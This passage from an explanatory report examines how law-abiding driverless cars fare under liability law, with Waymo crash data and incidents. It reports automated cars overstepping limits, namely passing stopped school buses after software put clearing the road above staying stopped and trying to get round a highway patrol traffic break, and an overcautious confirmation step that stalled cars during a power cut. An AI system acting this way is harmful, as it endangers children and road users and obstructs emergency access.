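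None of these tests depends on the traffic code. A planner that ignores jaywalkers until they are 15 m away could fail either design test even if it drives lawfully, though the claimant may have a hard time proving it. Cowan advises lawyers to plead negligence as well, because product claims are narrower and harder to prove, and because a company can be careless in how it deploys or supervises a system that works as designed.

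Manufacturers can usually tell a jury that their product met official safety standards. Wittlin, in *Evidence of Compliance*, describes the traditional American rule as allowing such evidence without making it decisive. In late 2023, however, Pennsylvania's Supreme Court broadly barred it from product liability cases. Montana's highest court had already rejected the usual rule in *Malcolm v. Evenflo Co. Inc*, a case about a child's car seat. A judge who wrote separately agreed with the court that such evidence would bring questions of reasonableness into a strict liability claim.

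These rulings concern standards for how companies build products. A record of obeying traffic law is even less relevant, because a car can drive lawfully for years with a design flaw that matters only when a child runs into the road.

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, while the 1985 directive continues to cover earlier ones. Roussou and colleagues say the new directive imposes strict liability for defective products, and they report the view that it can cover automated vehicles without amendment. The directive explicitly treats software as a product, which settles a long-running argument about whether a manufacturer could be liable for a program.

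Under the directive, a manufacturer is not liable if the defect is due to the product's compliance with legal requirements. This defence looks promising for an obedient car, but courts may decide that traffic rules don't count, because most of them regulate how people drive and not how companies build cars. Manufacturers could reasonably reply that UN Regulation 157 requires an automated lane-keeping system to obey local traffic law, which arguably makes the traffic code a requirement for the product.

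The manufacturer would find it harder to show that obeying the law *caused* the defect. A speed limit of 50 km/h doesn't require a car to pass a school at 50, and a green light doesn't require it to continue towards someone in the road. The manufacturer could have chosen a safer, lawful design. The defence would be stronger if the traffic code prohibited the safer manoeuvre, as a ban on crossing a double line might. Even then, the manufacturer would have to account for any legal exception that the software ignored.

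### Holding the computer to a human standard

The engineer Koopman (2023), in *A Liability (Duty of Care) Approach for Automated Vehicles in Three Parts*, thinks product liability is the wrong tool for everyday crashes. He and the law professor William Widen propose that the law treat an ADS as a "computer driver" that can be negligent in the same way as a person. The manufacturer would pay for the computer driver's negligence, and product liability would keep its usual role.

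The draft statute in *Liability Rules for Automated Vehicle* (Widen and Koopman, 2024) would compare the computer with an attentive and unimpaired human driver in similar circumstances. The computer would be negligent if it took less care than that driver would have. In the green-light example, the claimant would only have to show that an attentive driver would have noticed the pedestrian and slowed down, and nobody would have to find the flaw in the planner. Whether the car obeyed the traffic code would not settle whether the computer was negligent.

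Koopman specifies a reasonable driver rather than an average one. The average driver is sometimes tired, distracted or speeding. Most vehicles in the German highway recordings broke a formalised rule, so a manufacturer that only had to match ordinary driving could defend a lot of bad driving.

In the United States, the federal government regulates vehicle equipment and the states regulate drivers, so liability could shift from state to federal control when equipment replaces the driver. Widen and Koopman (2023) argue in *Winning the Imitation Game* that their proposed "computer driver" category would keep liability under state control.

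Widen and Koopman's *The Awkward Middle for Automated Vehicles* covers cars in which a human shares the driving. It distinguishes testing, autonomous, supervisory and conventional modes, and proposes rules for when responsibility passes from one driver to the other. Under their 2024 draft, a person who is taking over has some time during which the law can't find them at fault. Without such limits, a manufacturer could escape liability by blaming whoever was behind the wheel.

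One objection to a human standard is that it may be too low for a machine. Lidar can detect a person in dark clothing on an unlit road whom an attentive driver would miss. If the car detected that person and its planner failed to brake, a comparison with human care might clear the manufacturer. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) discusses a proposal by the legal scholar Mihailis Diamantis to compare an AI system with both humans and other algorithms. As the paper describes it, this standard could rise as the technology improves, at least if courts can get evidence about what competing systems would have done.

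A fleet's good safety record isn't a strong argument against making its manufacturer pay compensation. Manufacturers may object that the standard is too demanding, because a fleet could crash far less often than human drivers and they would still have to pay for each occasional mistake that no attentive person would make. Roussou and colleagues relay a similar worry about product liability, that juries will treat the unusual failures of safer cars as defects and discourage companies from developing them. But a human driver with thirty years of safe driving still has to pay after carelessly hitting someone, and a safer fleet will have fewer claims to pay.

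The proposal also does little to help engineers decide in advance what the car should do, because a jury applies the standard after the crash. And it leaves some victims worse off than German law would. If a lorry hid the pedestrian and no attentive driver could have stopped, the pedestrian would get nothing under the proposal. American courts can soften this with *res ipsa loquitur*, a doctrine under which they presume carelessness when an accident is of a kind that ordinarily happens only through negligence. *Law Proofing the Future* notes that it was useful in litigation over Toyota cars that suddenly accelerated. The doctrine would do less for someone who ran into the road, since such accidents often happen without negligence by the driver.

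### Recent lawsuits

The lawsuits of 2025 and 2026 have so far given little guidance on whether an operator of driverless cars can defend itself by proving that its car obeyed the traffic code. Some may never produce a public ruling because, as Cowan explains, Waymo's terms of use send account holders' injury claims to private arbitration. Pedestrians, cyclists and other drivers without an account can still go to court.

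The largest verdict involved a human driver using Tesla's driver assistance. In 2025 a jury found the driver 67% responsible and Tesla 33% responsible for the death of Naibel Benavides Leon in a crash, according to Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla*. Tesla's share of the compensation was about $42.5 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages against the company alone. The judge denied Tesla's post-trial motions in February 2026, according to Changing Lanes' *Robotaxi Companies Must Always Pay*. The case did not test the defence that an ADS had obeyed the law, because the human was supposed to be supervising. But it counts against the idea that finding one party mostly at fault clears everyone else.

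Tesla settled another case before a court could rule on it. In 2023, a car using Tesla's Full Self-Driving system killed a pedestrian in Arizona (Chen, 2026, *Tesla settles lawsuit over fatal pedestrian crash involving Full Self-Driving*). The crash also led to a federal defect investigation (Claims Journal, 2026, *Tesla Settles Lawsuit Over Deadly Crash Involving Full Self-Driving*).

The cyclist Jenifer Hanki sued Waymo over an incident in a San Francisco bike lane in February 2025. According to her lawyers at Bay Area Bicycle Law, she was riding in the lane when a passenger opened the door of a stopped Waymo car into her path. Instalaw's *Complaint for Monetary and Punitive Damages* (2025) accuses Waymo of negligence and strict product liability, as well as intentional battery and infliction of emotional distress. Even if Waymo showed that the car had stopped lawfully, a court could still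 ask whether the company should have done more to keep passengers from opening doors into cyclists.

*Changing Lanes*, a newsletter, says that Waymo has never lost a verdict like Tesla's and attributes this to Waymo's willingness to accept operational liability in advance. If this is right, Waymo, the company with the most driverless miles, isn't relying on obedience to traffic law to avoid paying.

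### Moral blame after legal compliance

People may think a company behaved badly even when nobody owes damages. D'Amato and colleagues argue that a car that meets its legal duties has also met its ethical ones. They regard driving as a social contract whose terms include the traffic code, the duty of care and the courts' interpretations of both. In their view, legislators and judges have already balanced safety against mobility for the public, so engineers don't need a separate moral theory.

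They mainly argue against the utilitarian view that a car should minimise the total harm in a crash. They say that no traffic law requires this and that it could mean sacrificing one person to save others. They cite the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson, who borrowed Ronald Dworkin's remark that "rights trump utility" in her work on the trolley problem. But the contract includes the duty of care, so a company whose car hit a clearly visible pedestrian would have failed ethically as well as legally, even if the car had a green light.

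But D'Amato and colleagues don't quite stick to it. They consider a car that created an emergency and so might be unable to claim necessity as a legal defence for breaking a rule. They write that the ethical outcome would still be to avoid harming people, even if the car was arguably at fault. This is surely right, but it judges the car by a standard other than whether the law would excuse it. They could reply that the duty of care still requires the car to avoid the harm, but then the law would require an action that it doesn't excuse.

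Kirchmair (2023), in *How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars*, observes that most legal systems have declined to settle whether someone may cause one person's death to save others. Suppose a car's brakes fail and it must hit either a group of two or a group of three. All five people are owed the same duty of care, so the rule against sacrificing one person's rights for another's doesn't settle which group the engineer should have the car hit. Kirchmair thinks legislators, not private companies, should decide such cases. He finds that Germany's 2021 law on autonomous driving, which requires an accident-avoidance system, still leaves too much unsettled. Until lawmakers act, a manufacturer can meet every legal duty and still have to make a moral choice.

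Escaping punishment also doesn't show that someone acted well. In 1915 the German jurist Josef Kohler imagined a driver who could no longer stop and would kill someone whether he went straight, left or right. Kohler asked whether the state could punish him for steering. A court might excuse such a driver partly because he had only an instant to react. The people who program a car have months to decide, and Kirchmair stresses that they do so "in cold blood".

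Most dilemmas of this kind will be very rare, so a more ordinary example may better test the social-contract view. Suppose a driverless taxi passes a cyclist lying injured at the roadside after a fall that did not involve the taxi. In much of the United States, a passer-by has no general legal duty to help. But the taxi has cameras and a connection to staff who could call an ambulance, as a Waymo worker in Michigan did after the Santa Monica crash. If the company knew that its cars could recognise an injured person and chose to have them drive on, it would deserve blame even if it had broken no law.

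## Where strict obedience has caused danger or stranded vehicles

A driverless car can cause trouble by obeying a traffic rule, by breaking one, or by stopping when no rule requires it to. A video of a robotaxi blocking a street rarely shows which happened, but the remedies differ. Letting a car depart from a rule helps only if the rule was the problem. It doesn't help a car that has stopped because of a fault, and it could make matters worse for a fleet that already drives past stopped school buses.

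Nearly all the evidence concerns Waymo. Every operator in the United States must report crashes, but IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) notes that only Waymo voluntarily reports its driverless mileage, so nobody can calculate other companies' crash rates per mile.

### The overall crash record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver, mostly in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area and Los Angeles. Waymo compares their crashes with those that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places. It reports 95% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries (about three instead of 58) and 82% fewer with any injury (about 180 instead of 1,020). These totals include crashes that were entirely someone else's fault. The table shows injury crashes for the most common types of crash.

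| Type of injury crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at a junction | 404 | 15 |
| Front of one vehicle into the rear of another | 169 | 88 |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 |
| Between vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 |

Waymo takes its own crash figures from the reports it must file with NHTSA, and the human figures from police records. Roughly a third of human injury crashes go unreported to the police, so Waymo raises the human figure to compensate. Without that adjustment, Waymo's reduction in injury crashes compared with human drivers would still be about three-quarters. Waymo also weights the human figure towards the areas where its cars drive most, because crashes are more frequent in dense parts of a city.

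*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, compares Waymo's crash rate with that of human drivers. The researchers read operators' accounts of 736 crashes from 2021 to 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. Over 50 million driverless miles, Waymo had 64 crashes that met this test, or 1.28 per million miles. Human drivers had 4.06 per million, so Waymo's rate was 68% lower. It was 76% lower in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco.

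The two comparisons differ most in San Francisco. Waymo puts the human rate of injury crashes there at 6.71 per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues put it at about 1.3. Part of the difference comes from the adjustment for unreported crashes, and part from geography, since the IIHS area includes Oakland and other places around the bay where Waymo's cars were not driving. Waymo's figure probably fits its own streets better, but it depends on a model of how risk varies across the city. Both comparisons clearly favour Waymo, but the size of its advantage is less certain than a figure like 82% suggests.

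These numbers have other limits. About half of the Waymo cars in the 64 crashes had nobody inside, so there were fewer people to injure. Neither comparison covers freeways. A crash count also leaves out illegal manoeuvres that happen to hurt nobody and cars that block a street for an hour.

The totals also don't show how many crashes came from obeying or breaking a rule. When Waymo's fleet had driven 96 million miles, the newsletter Understanding AI looked at 45 of the fleet's most serious crashes. The crash that was most clearly Waymo's fault happened because a wheel came off, which had nothing to do with traffic law.

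### Rear-end crashes

Front-to-rear crashes make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes, compared with about a sixth of those expected from human drivers. If strict rule-following causes crashes, they are likely to be front-to-rear, because a car that obeys the law may slow or stop when the driver behind doesn't expect it.

In most of these crashes, someone else runs into the automated car. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) analysed federal reports from all operators for 2021 to 2024. In the more serious rear-end crashes, an automated car hit the vehicle ahead about once for every eight times it was hit from behind (a ratio of 0.121, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.05 to 0.23). For human-driven cars the ratio is 1, because each such crash has one vehicle in front and one behind.

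A ratio that low is good evidence that automated cars seldom run into the car ahead. It doesn't show whether their driving leads others to run into them, since the ratio would fall just as far if the automated cars had only stopped hitting other vehicles. Finding out requires a rate per mile. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's driverless cars ran into the back of another vehicle twice in 50 million miles, where human drivers would have done so about 22 times. Other vehicles ran into the back of a Waymo car 13 times, compared with about 22 times for human-driven cars over the same distance. That is 40% fewer, but with so few crashes the confidence interval runs from 65% fewer to 3% more.

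Waymo's larger dataset suggests that the advantage may be smaller. Its cars had 34 front-to-rear crashes in which an airbag went off, compared with 57 expected for human drivers. The human-driven car would have been in front in about half of those 57, or 28. If Jang's ratio applies to the 34, the Waymo car was in front in about 30. On this rough estimate, human drivers rear-ended Waymo cars about as often as they rear-ended each other.

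The data don't support the idea that law-abiding cars are rear-ended far more often than other cars. Obedience could still cause some of these crashes without raising the total, if other features of the cars' driving prevent a similar number.

Jang looked for signs that abrupt braking caused rear-end crashes involving automated cars. The automated car was standing still at impact in 52% of these crashes, compared with 65% for human-driven cars, and Jang concluded that the data showed no such effect. This test is weak because a car that brakes sharply may still be moving when the driver behind hits it, so abrupt braking could produce the lower figure.

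The IIHS researchers came closer to examining causes. They studied 53 front-to-rear crashes involving all the companies' automated cars and judged that the automated car was or may have been the main contributor in seven, although it hit the other vehicle in only three of the 53. So in at least four crashes, the researchers thought the automated car might be mainly responsible even though the other vehicle hit it. An investigator would need to know how hard the automated car braked, and why, to tell whether it was obeying a rule.

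The public reports are a poor source for this because the operators write them. Jang used a language model to work out from each written account which vehicle had hit the other. The recorded points of contact showed that the automated car had hit the other vehicle in 26 crashes, but the model reached that answer from the text in only seven of them. Jang therefore based the rear-end ratio on the contact points.

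### Obedient driving among human drivers

Concern about rear-end crashes goes back to the first test cars, which had safety drivers aboard. *Data-Driven Analysis of Crash Patterns in SAE Level 2 and Level 4* (2025) reports that a 2015 study of cars run by Google, Delphi and Audi found more crashes per million miles than for conventional cars. Jang cites a later review of Californian reports from 2014 to 2017, in which most crashes happened when another driver rear-ended a test car that was stopped or nearly stopped. But California required companies to report any damage, and human drivers rarely report a scratched bumper. In 2017, Teoh and a colleague counted only crashes that met the threshold for a police report and found that Google's rate was 64% lower than that of human drivers.

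Obeying a stop sign could contribute to a crash. Suppose a self-driving car stops fully at the line, and the driver 4 m behind expects it to roll through at 5 mph. If she keeps rolling at that speed while she looks left for two seconds, she covers about 4.5 m and hits the car. She would probably be legally at fault, and rightly, but the crash would not have happened if the self-driving car had also rolled through. Programming cars to roll through stop signs would prevent some crashes of this kind, but it would put anyone crossing in front at greater risk.

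Keeping to the speed limit in faster traffic creates a similar mismatch. If a car does 65 mph while everyone else does 75, the drivers behind gain about 4.5 m on it every second. An attentive driver has plenty of time to slow down or change lanes, but one who looks at a phone for five seconds gets more than 22 m closer before reacting. Teoh told Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026) that Waymo's cars, "to our knowledge", don't speed. The crash comparisons provide little evidence about whether this is dangerous on fast roads, because they leave out freeways.

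Waiting for a large gap at a junction holds up the drivers behind, and in heavy traffic one may not come for a long time. But waiting probably also prevents crashes. Drivers turning across oncoming traffic often misjudge the gap, and Jang found that the share of crashes that happened during such turns was less than half as large for driverless cars as for human drivers. Waymo's cars also had 15 injury crashes at junctions, against 404 expected. Neither figure shows how much of the difference comes from waiting, since the cars also watch every direction at once and don't get distracted.

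Other drivers may take advantage of cautious cars. Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles*, used Waymo's recordings of highway traffic to measure how much room drivers left when they cut in. The median gap was 7.58 m in front of a Waymo car and 9.57 m in front of a human-driven one, and drivers also cut in at higher speeds in front of the Waymo. The researchers suggest that people have learned to expect conservative, rule-based driving from these cars. That is plausible, but the study did not measure drivers' expectations, and the difference is small compared with how much gaps vary. Closer cut-ins add to the difficulty with formulas like RSS, which require a car to drop back each time someone fills its safe gap.

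Google's early cars, capped at 25 mph, were extremely cautious, and Waymo has since made its cars more assertive in some situations. Its software now has features to keep cars from holding up buses and other priority vehicles. After a power cut in December 2025, Waymo also changed the software so that cars would cross unlit junctions "more decisively". Both changes address cars getting in other people's way, and neither is evidence that Waymo has relaxed its approach to speed limits or stop signs.

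### Stalled at dark signals and a green light

A power cut on Saturday 20 December 2025 affected about a third of San Francisco and put traffic lights out at major junctions. *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* (Mijares Torres, 2025) reported that Waymo cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing. Waymo announced a little after 7 p.m. that it had suspended its service, according to Mission Local (2025), and said on Sunday afternoon that the cars were back on the roads.

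Some Waymo cars held up traffic during the outage while they waited for remote staff to confirm that it was safe to go, although the traffic rule would have let them proceed. Waymo programs its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, so a car should stop and then take its turn. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Sometimes, however, a car asked for confirmation first, and the outage produced so many of these requests at once that a backlog built up.

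A small increase in requests can make waits much longer. Suppose, for illustration, that the staff can answer 20 requests a minute. Hardly any car waits long when 15 requests come in each minute, but at 25 the backlog grows by five a minute. After half an hour, 150 cars are waiting, and a new request takes seven and a half minutes to reach the front. Waymo's account doesn't include the number of requests or stalled cars, so the 7,000 successful crossings can't be converted into a failure rate.

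Waymo had introduced the confirmation requests "out of an abundance of caution" when its fleet was smaller, and says they worked well in smaller outages. The cars stalled because of a company precaution that the traffic code didn't require. A car stopped in the middle of a street may be breaking the code, which generally forbids obstructing traffic.

Stopped robotaxis were blocking other robotaxis, according to a commentary from Stanford Law School's Center for Internet and Society. Staff might have to free the cars in a particular order, which is difficult if they deal with each car separately.

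The outage also disrupted mobile phone networks. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) warned that hundreds of cars could stop in the road if they lost contact with their remote staff during an earthquake, flood or fire, when fire engines and ambulances most need clear streets. It didn't document any case of a Waymo car delaying an ambulance in December. Waymo said it had paused its service partly to keep its cars out of the way of emergency vehicles, and had instructed the cars to pull over and park before returning to their depots in waves.

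Waymo's fix was to give the cars information about regional outages so they would hesitate less at dark junctions. It also promised to revise its emergency procedures. The software change should reduce the backlog, but it means relying more on the cars' own decisions at junctions where other drivers may also be confused. Koopman, the engineer who proposed holding computer drivers to a human standard, said in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that regulators would be "derelict" if they didn't now require proof that the cars could cope with an earthquake.

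California's July 2026 rules address part of this. Maxwell reports that companies must let emergency crews reach a remote operator within 30 seconds, and that local officials can order them to clear an area of driverless cars within two minutes. The California DMV explains that cars inside the area must then leave and no more may enter. A company could comply easily if its cars were moving normally, but would struggle if they were already stuck behind one another at dark junctions.

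In another stoppage, shown in a video posted in May 2026, a driver was stuck behind two Waymo cars that didn't move when the light turned green. She sat through ten green lights before calling 911, and the cars had not moved after 50 minutes, according to *‘The Light Turns Green And The Waymos Won’t Move’* (Wilson, 2026). The cause may have been a technical fault or an unanswered request for help. Strict obedience is an unlikely cause, because traffic law doesn't normally require a driver to wait through ten green lights.

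### Driving past school buses

In Texas, drivers must stop for a school bus with its red lights and stop arm showing, and stay stopped. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars repeatedly failed to do this in Texas and elsewhere. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which contains Waymo's explanation, dates the first known case to 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus, then drove on before the stop arm retracted.

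These cars broke the law because features meant to keep them from holding up priority vehicles, which also applied to school buses, overrode the duty to stay stopped. After Waymo released an update in August that changed how the software predicted other road users' behavior, a car waiting for a school bus would sometimes calculate that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and would move off to clear the road. The fix stopped the software from putting clearing the road ahead of staying stopped. The case is a warning to anyone who wants cars to weigh rules against other goals.

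Waymo installed the fix between 5 and 17 November and announced a recall of 3,067 vehicles in December. It knew of 12 citations linked to the fault and no collisions. But the school district in Austin, Texas, had documented 19 incidents by late November, according to *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025), an email from NHTSA to Waymo. Five of them happened after Waymo wrote to the district on 5 November to reassure it about its software updates, according to Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*. Some of the cars in those five incidents may not have had the fix yet, since it didn't reach the whole fleet until 17 November.

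That can't explain the later incidents. By January 2026 the district had recorded 23, and Education Week (2026) reported that they had continued after the recall. The district had asked Waymo to stay off the roads while children travelled to and from school. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported that Waymo refused and said the update had made its cars better than human drivers in these situations.

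One of the January incidents had a different cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes how an empty Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus on 12 January. It then asked remote staff, "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past while children were boarding. The software had correctly stopped and asked for help, and the agent's answer came quickly enough but was wrong. In the San Francisco power cut, cars got stuck because answers came too slowly.

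Five human drivers also passed that bus, four of them while the Waymo was waiting. Waymo may well be right that its cars do better than people, but that comparison would not reassure many parents, and the district easily identified the rule Waymo's cars were breaking.

### Construction zones and the freeway ban

Waymo's freeway problems also came from failures to obey. On 18 May 2026, several of its cars drove into active construction zones, and the company paused freeway rides in several cities that month. In June it recalled nearly 4,000 robotaxis because some had driven past ramp closures into construction sites (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*). Its recall report described more than a dozen such incursions (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). Freeway rides resumed later in the year.

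On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered a closed section of US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. In a second incident, which Potter dates to the next day, California Highway Patrol cars were running a traffic break on Interstate 280, driving slowly across the lanes to hold back the vehicles behind them. A Waymo car tried to pass, and an officer swerved in front of it to slow it down. Maxwell describes the car as speeding past other traffic and using its turn signal as it tried to get round the patrol cars.

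The California DMV banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November. Its spokesperson told KQED, in *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026), that the latest incidents had happened despite the restrictions and corrective measures that followed those in May. Before the ban ends, Waymo must show that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles. Waymo replied that there had been no injuries or collisions, according to ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026), and it suspended freeway rides in its other markets while it reviewed its performance.

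These cars did not go wrong by obeying the law too strictly, but a checker like the one Rizaldi and Althoff proposed might not have caught the problem. If a car's sensors failed to detect the cones closing a ramp, its log could show no violation even as the car drove into the work zone.

Potter notes that Waymo has answered earlier criticism by citing its 95% reduction in serious crashes. That figure is impressive, but it comes from surface streets, so it doesn't measure how safe the cars are on freeways.

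## Crossing a double line to pass an obstacle

No traffic rule held the car back in most of those incidents, but when a van has stalled beside a double centre line, the rule against crossing it may stop the car. Around 2015, the trade publication WardsAuto asked its readers how long a self-driving car should wait in this situation before it breaks the law and crosses. It reported Gerdes's view that the ethics of automated driving was in practice less about life and death than about questions like this one.

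HeraldNet's *What are the 'ethics' of self-driving cars?* described a similar case that Gerdes's lab staged with a driverless buggy on a closed street. Sawhorses and traffic cones beside a double yellow line represented a road crew working over a manhole. The buggy veered at the last moment and nearly hit the cones. Gerdes and his student Sarah Thornton later studied whether a planner should treat such a line as a constraint or a cost. HeraldNet presented the case as a choice between obeying the law and sparing the crew, but drivers in many places don't face that choice, because the law against crossing the line makes an exception for obstacles.

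### What the line forbids

The Uniform Vehicle Code lets American road authorities mark no-passing zones where driving on the left would be "especially hazardous". Drivers may not go left of the line there. But NCUTCD's *2000 UVC Definitions and Chapter 11 (Rules of the Road)* makes an exception when an obstruction makes it necessary to drive left of the centre. The driver must then yield to any oncoming vehicle close enough to be an immediate hazard.

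The exception for obstructions also lifts the Code's bans on driving on the left near a blind crest or curve and within 100 feet of an intersection. Another rule requires a clear view ahead and a return to the right lane before coming within 200 feet of an approaching vehicle, but it applies only when overtaking a vehicle "proceeding in the same direction", which a stalled van is not. So the Code's specific rules are looser for passing a stalled van than for passing a slow tractor. A court would fill this gap with the duty of care, but a car programmed with only the specific rules could cross the double line on a blind crest.

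States vary in which exceptions they adopt. Illinois General Assembly's *Drive on right side of roadway* contains the obstruction exception in almost the same words, and New York State Senate's *Drive on right side of roadway; exceptions* (2014) adds another for passing cyclists, pedestrians and animals. These exceptions apply to the duty to keep right, so an engineer must check separately whether each state also lifts its ban on crossing no-passing lines.

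California's double-line rule has no exception for obstructions. The statute, in Justia's *2024 California Code* (2024), lets drivers cross double solid yellow lines to turn left, to make a U-turn, or where signs mark off-centre lanes. California DMV's *California Driver's Handbook* adds that drivers may cross when their side of the road is closed or blocked and construction or other signs direct them to. The right signs from a real road crew would therefore have let the buggy cross legally, but a van that has just broken down has no such signs around it.

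German law is equally strict. Drivers may not cross a solid centre line, single or double, even partly, and the rule has no exception for obstacles.

Britain has the longest list of permitted crossings. Rule 129 of the Highway Code, reproduced in the driving agency's *Lines and lane markings on the road*, allows a driver to cross a solid white line to enter premises or a side road. If the road is clear and crossing is necessary, the driver may also pass a stationary vehicle, or overtake a cycle, horse or road-maintenance vehicle moving at 10 mph or less. The regulations behind the Code, in *The significance of particular signs in Schedule 9*, also let drivers cross to avoid an accident, because of circumstances outside their control, or when a police officer or traffic warden directs them to.

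A program built only from the Highway Code would miss these extra permissions. It could also misapply the Code itself, because Rule 165, in *using the road 159 to 203*, forbids overtaking across a solid double line and covers the exceptions only by a reference to Rule 129.

The British regulations also forbid stopping on a two-lane road with this marking, though they excuse a driver who can't proceed because of circumstances outside the driver's control. If a self-driving car could lawfully pass the van but waits because its designers programmed it never to cross the line, its operator would struggle to use that excuse, since the designers chose that rule. The car may therefore be committing an infraction by waiting.

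Under the principles of D'Amato and colleagues, whether an ADS may cross depends on state law. Where the law has an exception for obstructions, the ADS may treat a double-parked vehicle as one and cross when that is reasonably safe. Where the rule is explicit, it should obey unless a collision is imminent. Applied consistently, these principles would let a car go round a stalled van in a state that uses the Uniform Vehicle Code's wording but leave it stuck behind the van in California.

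### Leaving a lane in Texas

The rules about staying in a lane are looser than the rules about centre lines. D'Amato and colleagues rely on *Leming v. Texas*, which allows drivers to leave their lane to avoid a fallen branch or a straying cyclist, and think developers can safely assume that this also applies to pedestrians and other fallen objects.

The ruling gives them less support than this suggests, partly because the case involved neither a branch nor a cyclist. In *Leming v. State* (2016), decided by the Texas Court of Criminal Appeals, a police officer had followed a Jeep for several minutes while it drifted between the kerb and the lane stripes at 13 mph below the limit. The driver pleaded guilty to driving while intoxicated but argued that the officer had no grounds to stop him. The court upheld the stop because the officer had reason to suspect intoxication. The judges split four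 to four on what the lane rule meant.

The four judges who mentioned the branch and the cyclist thought that leaving a lane could be an offence even when it was safe, if staying in it was practical. The Texas Court of Criminal Appeals rejected that view by six votes to three in *Hardin, Sheila Jo* (2022), holding that a driver violates the lane rule only by leaving the lane unsafely. In that case, a rear tyre of a rented truck had ridden over a lane stripe for a few seconds at night, with no other vehicles around except the police car behind.

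This reading is easier to encode than the 2016 one, because the planner no longer has to decide whether an object justifies leaving the lane, only whether the move is safe. But a developer who had encoded the 2016 reading would have had to change it six years later. Abbott (2024), writing for fellow Texas prosecutors in *Straightening out the FTMSL statute*, calls the lane rule "the most difficult statute to interpret".

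Neither case settles what a car may do at a double line. Both drivers had touched broken stripes between lanes running in the same direction, and the rule they were accused of violating requires a driver to stay in one lane only "as nearly as practical". In *Hardin*, the court wrote that if the statute had required drivers to stay *entirely* within a lane, "we might draw a different conclusion". A ban on crossing a double line is much closer to that stricter duty.

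### Deciding what the obstacle is

Where the law has an exception, the car has to work out whether it applies. The table shows the most likely reading of each legal text for six things that might block the lane on a road with a double line, assuming the other lane is clear. California and Germany have no exception for any of the six.

| In the lane ahead | Uniform Vehicle Code | British regulations | What the ADS must know |
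|---|---|---|---|
| Stalled car | May cross | May cross | Whether it will move off soon |
| Double-parked van | Probably may cross | May cross | Whether it is parked or waiting in traffic |
| Queue at a red light | May not cross | May not cross | Whether a signal further ahead is holding it up |
| Cyclist at 12 mph | Probably may not cross | May not cross | The cyclist's speed, to within 2 mph |
| Fallen branch | May cross | Probably may cross | Whether the car can get past within its lane |
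| Empty cardboard box | Probably may not cross | Probably may not cross | Whether the box is empty |

From behind, a stalled car, a double-parked van and the last vehicle in a queue can look almost identical. Hazard lights, an open bonnet or an empty driver's seat are good clues, but a driver can leave the hazard lights off, and a delivery driver may return within a minute. Both texts allow crossing the line only when necessary, and going round a van that is about to leave is hardly necessary.

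The requirement that crossing be necessary matters most when traffic is queuing. A car waiting at a red light is a "stationary vehicle" in the ordinary sense of the British regulations, so only that requirement stops an ADS from driving past the whole queue on the wrong side of the road. An engineer who encoded the list of permitted crossings but treated "necessary" as a formality would make the car dangerous.

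Waiting gives the car more evidence about whether the vehicle in front is queuing. If that vehicle hasn't moved after the light has turned green twice, and the road ahead of it is empty, it probably isn't. But heavy traffic can hold a real queue for several cycles. The two Waymo cars that sat through ten green lights in May 2026 would have looked like a queue at first, and a car behind them would have needed to reclassify them as an obstacle. A fixed waiting time would be too short at some junctions and needlessly long on an empty street.

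With a cyclist, the difficulty is measuring speed rather than recognizing the obstacle. The British limit of 10 mph is about 4.5 m/s, and 12 mph is about 5.4 m/s, so an error of 1 m/s can make the car misjudge whether it may cross the line. A cyclist may also climb a hill at 9 mph and speed up at the top, so that crossing is no longer permitted while the car is alongside. Under the Uniform Vehicle Code, it is unclear whether a moving cyclist counts as an obstruction. New York's text lists cyclists separately from obstructions, which suggests that its drafters didn't think the word obviously covered them.

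The car needs to measure the space the branch leaves. In a 3.5 m lane, a car 2 m wide can pass without touching the line if the branch reaches 1 m into the lane. If the branch reaches 2 m, the car has to cross the line unless it can drive over the branch. In Britain, the Highway Code's list of exceptions doesn't cover a branch because it isn't a vehicle, so the car would have to rely on the wider exception in the full regulations for circumstances outside the driver's control.

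The cardboard box is probably the hardest case. A driver can roll over an empty box without crossing the line, but a box full of floor tiles could wreck a wheel. Cameras and lidar can measure a box's size and shape but not its weight, although movement in the wind may suggest that it's empty. Treating every box as solid would make the car cross double lines to avoid litter, but the car will eventually hit something heavy if its planner assumes they are all empty. D'Amato and colleagues would let an ADS consult a human about ambiguous rules, and a car that has already stopped has time to do so.

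### How much clear road the car needs

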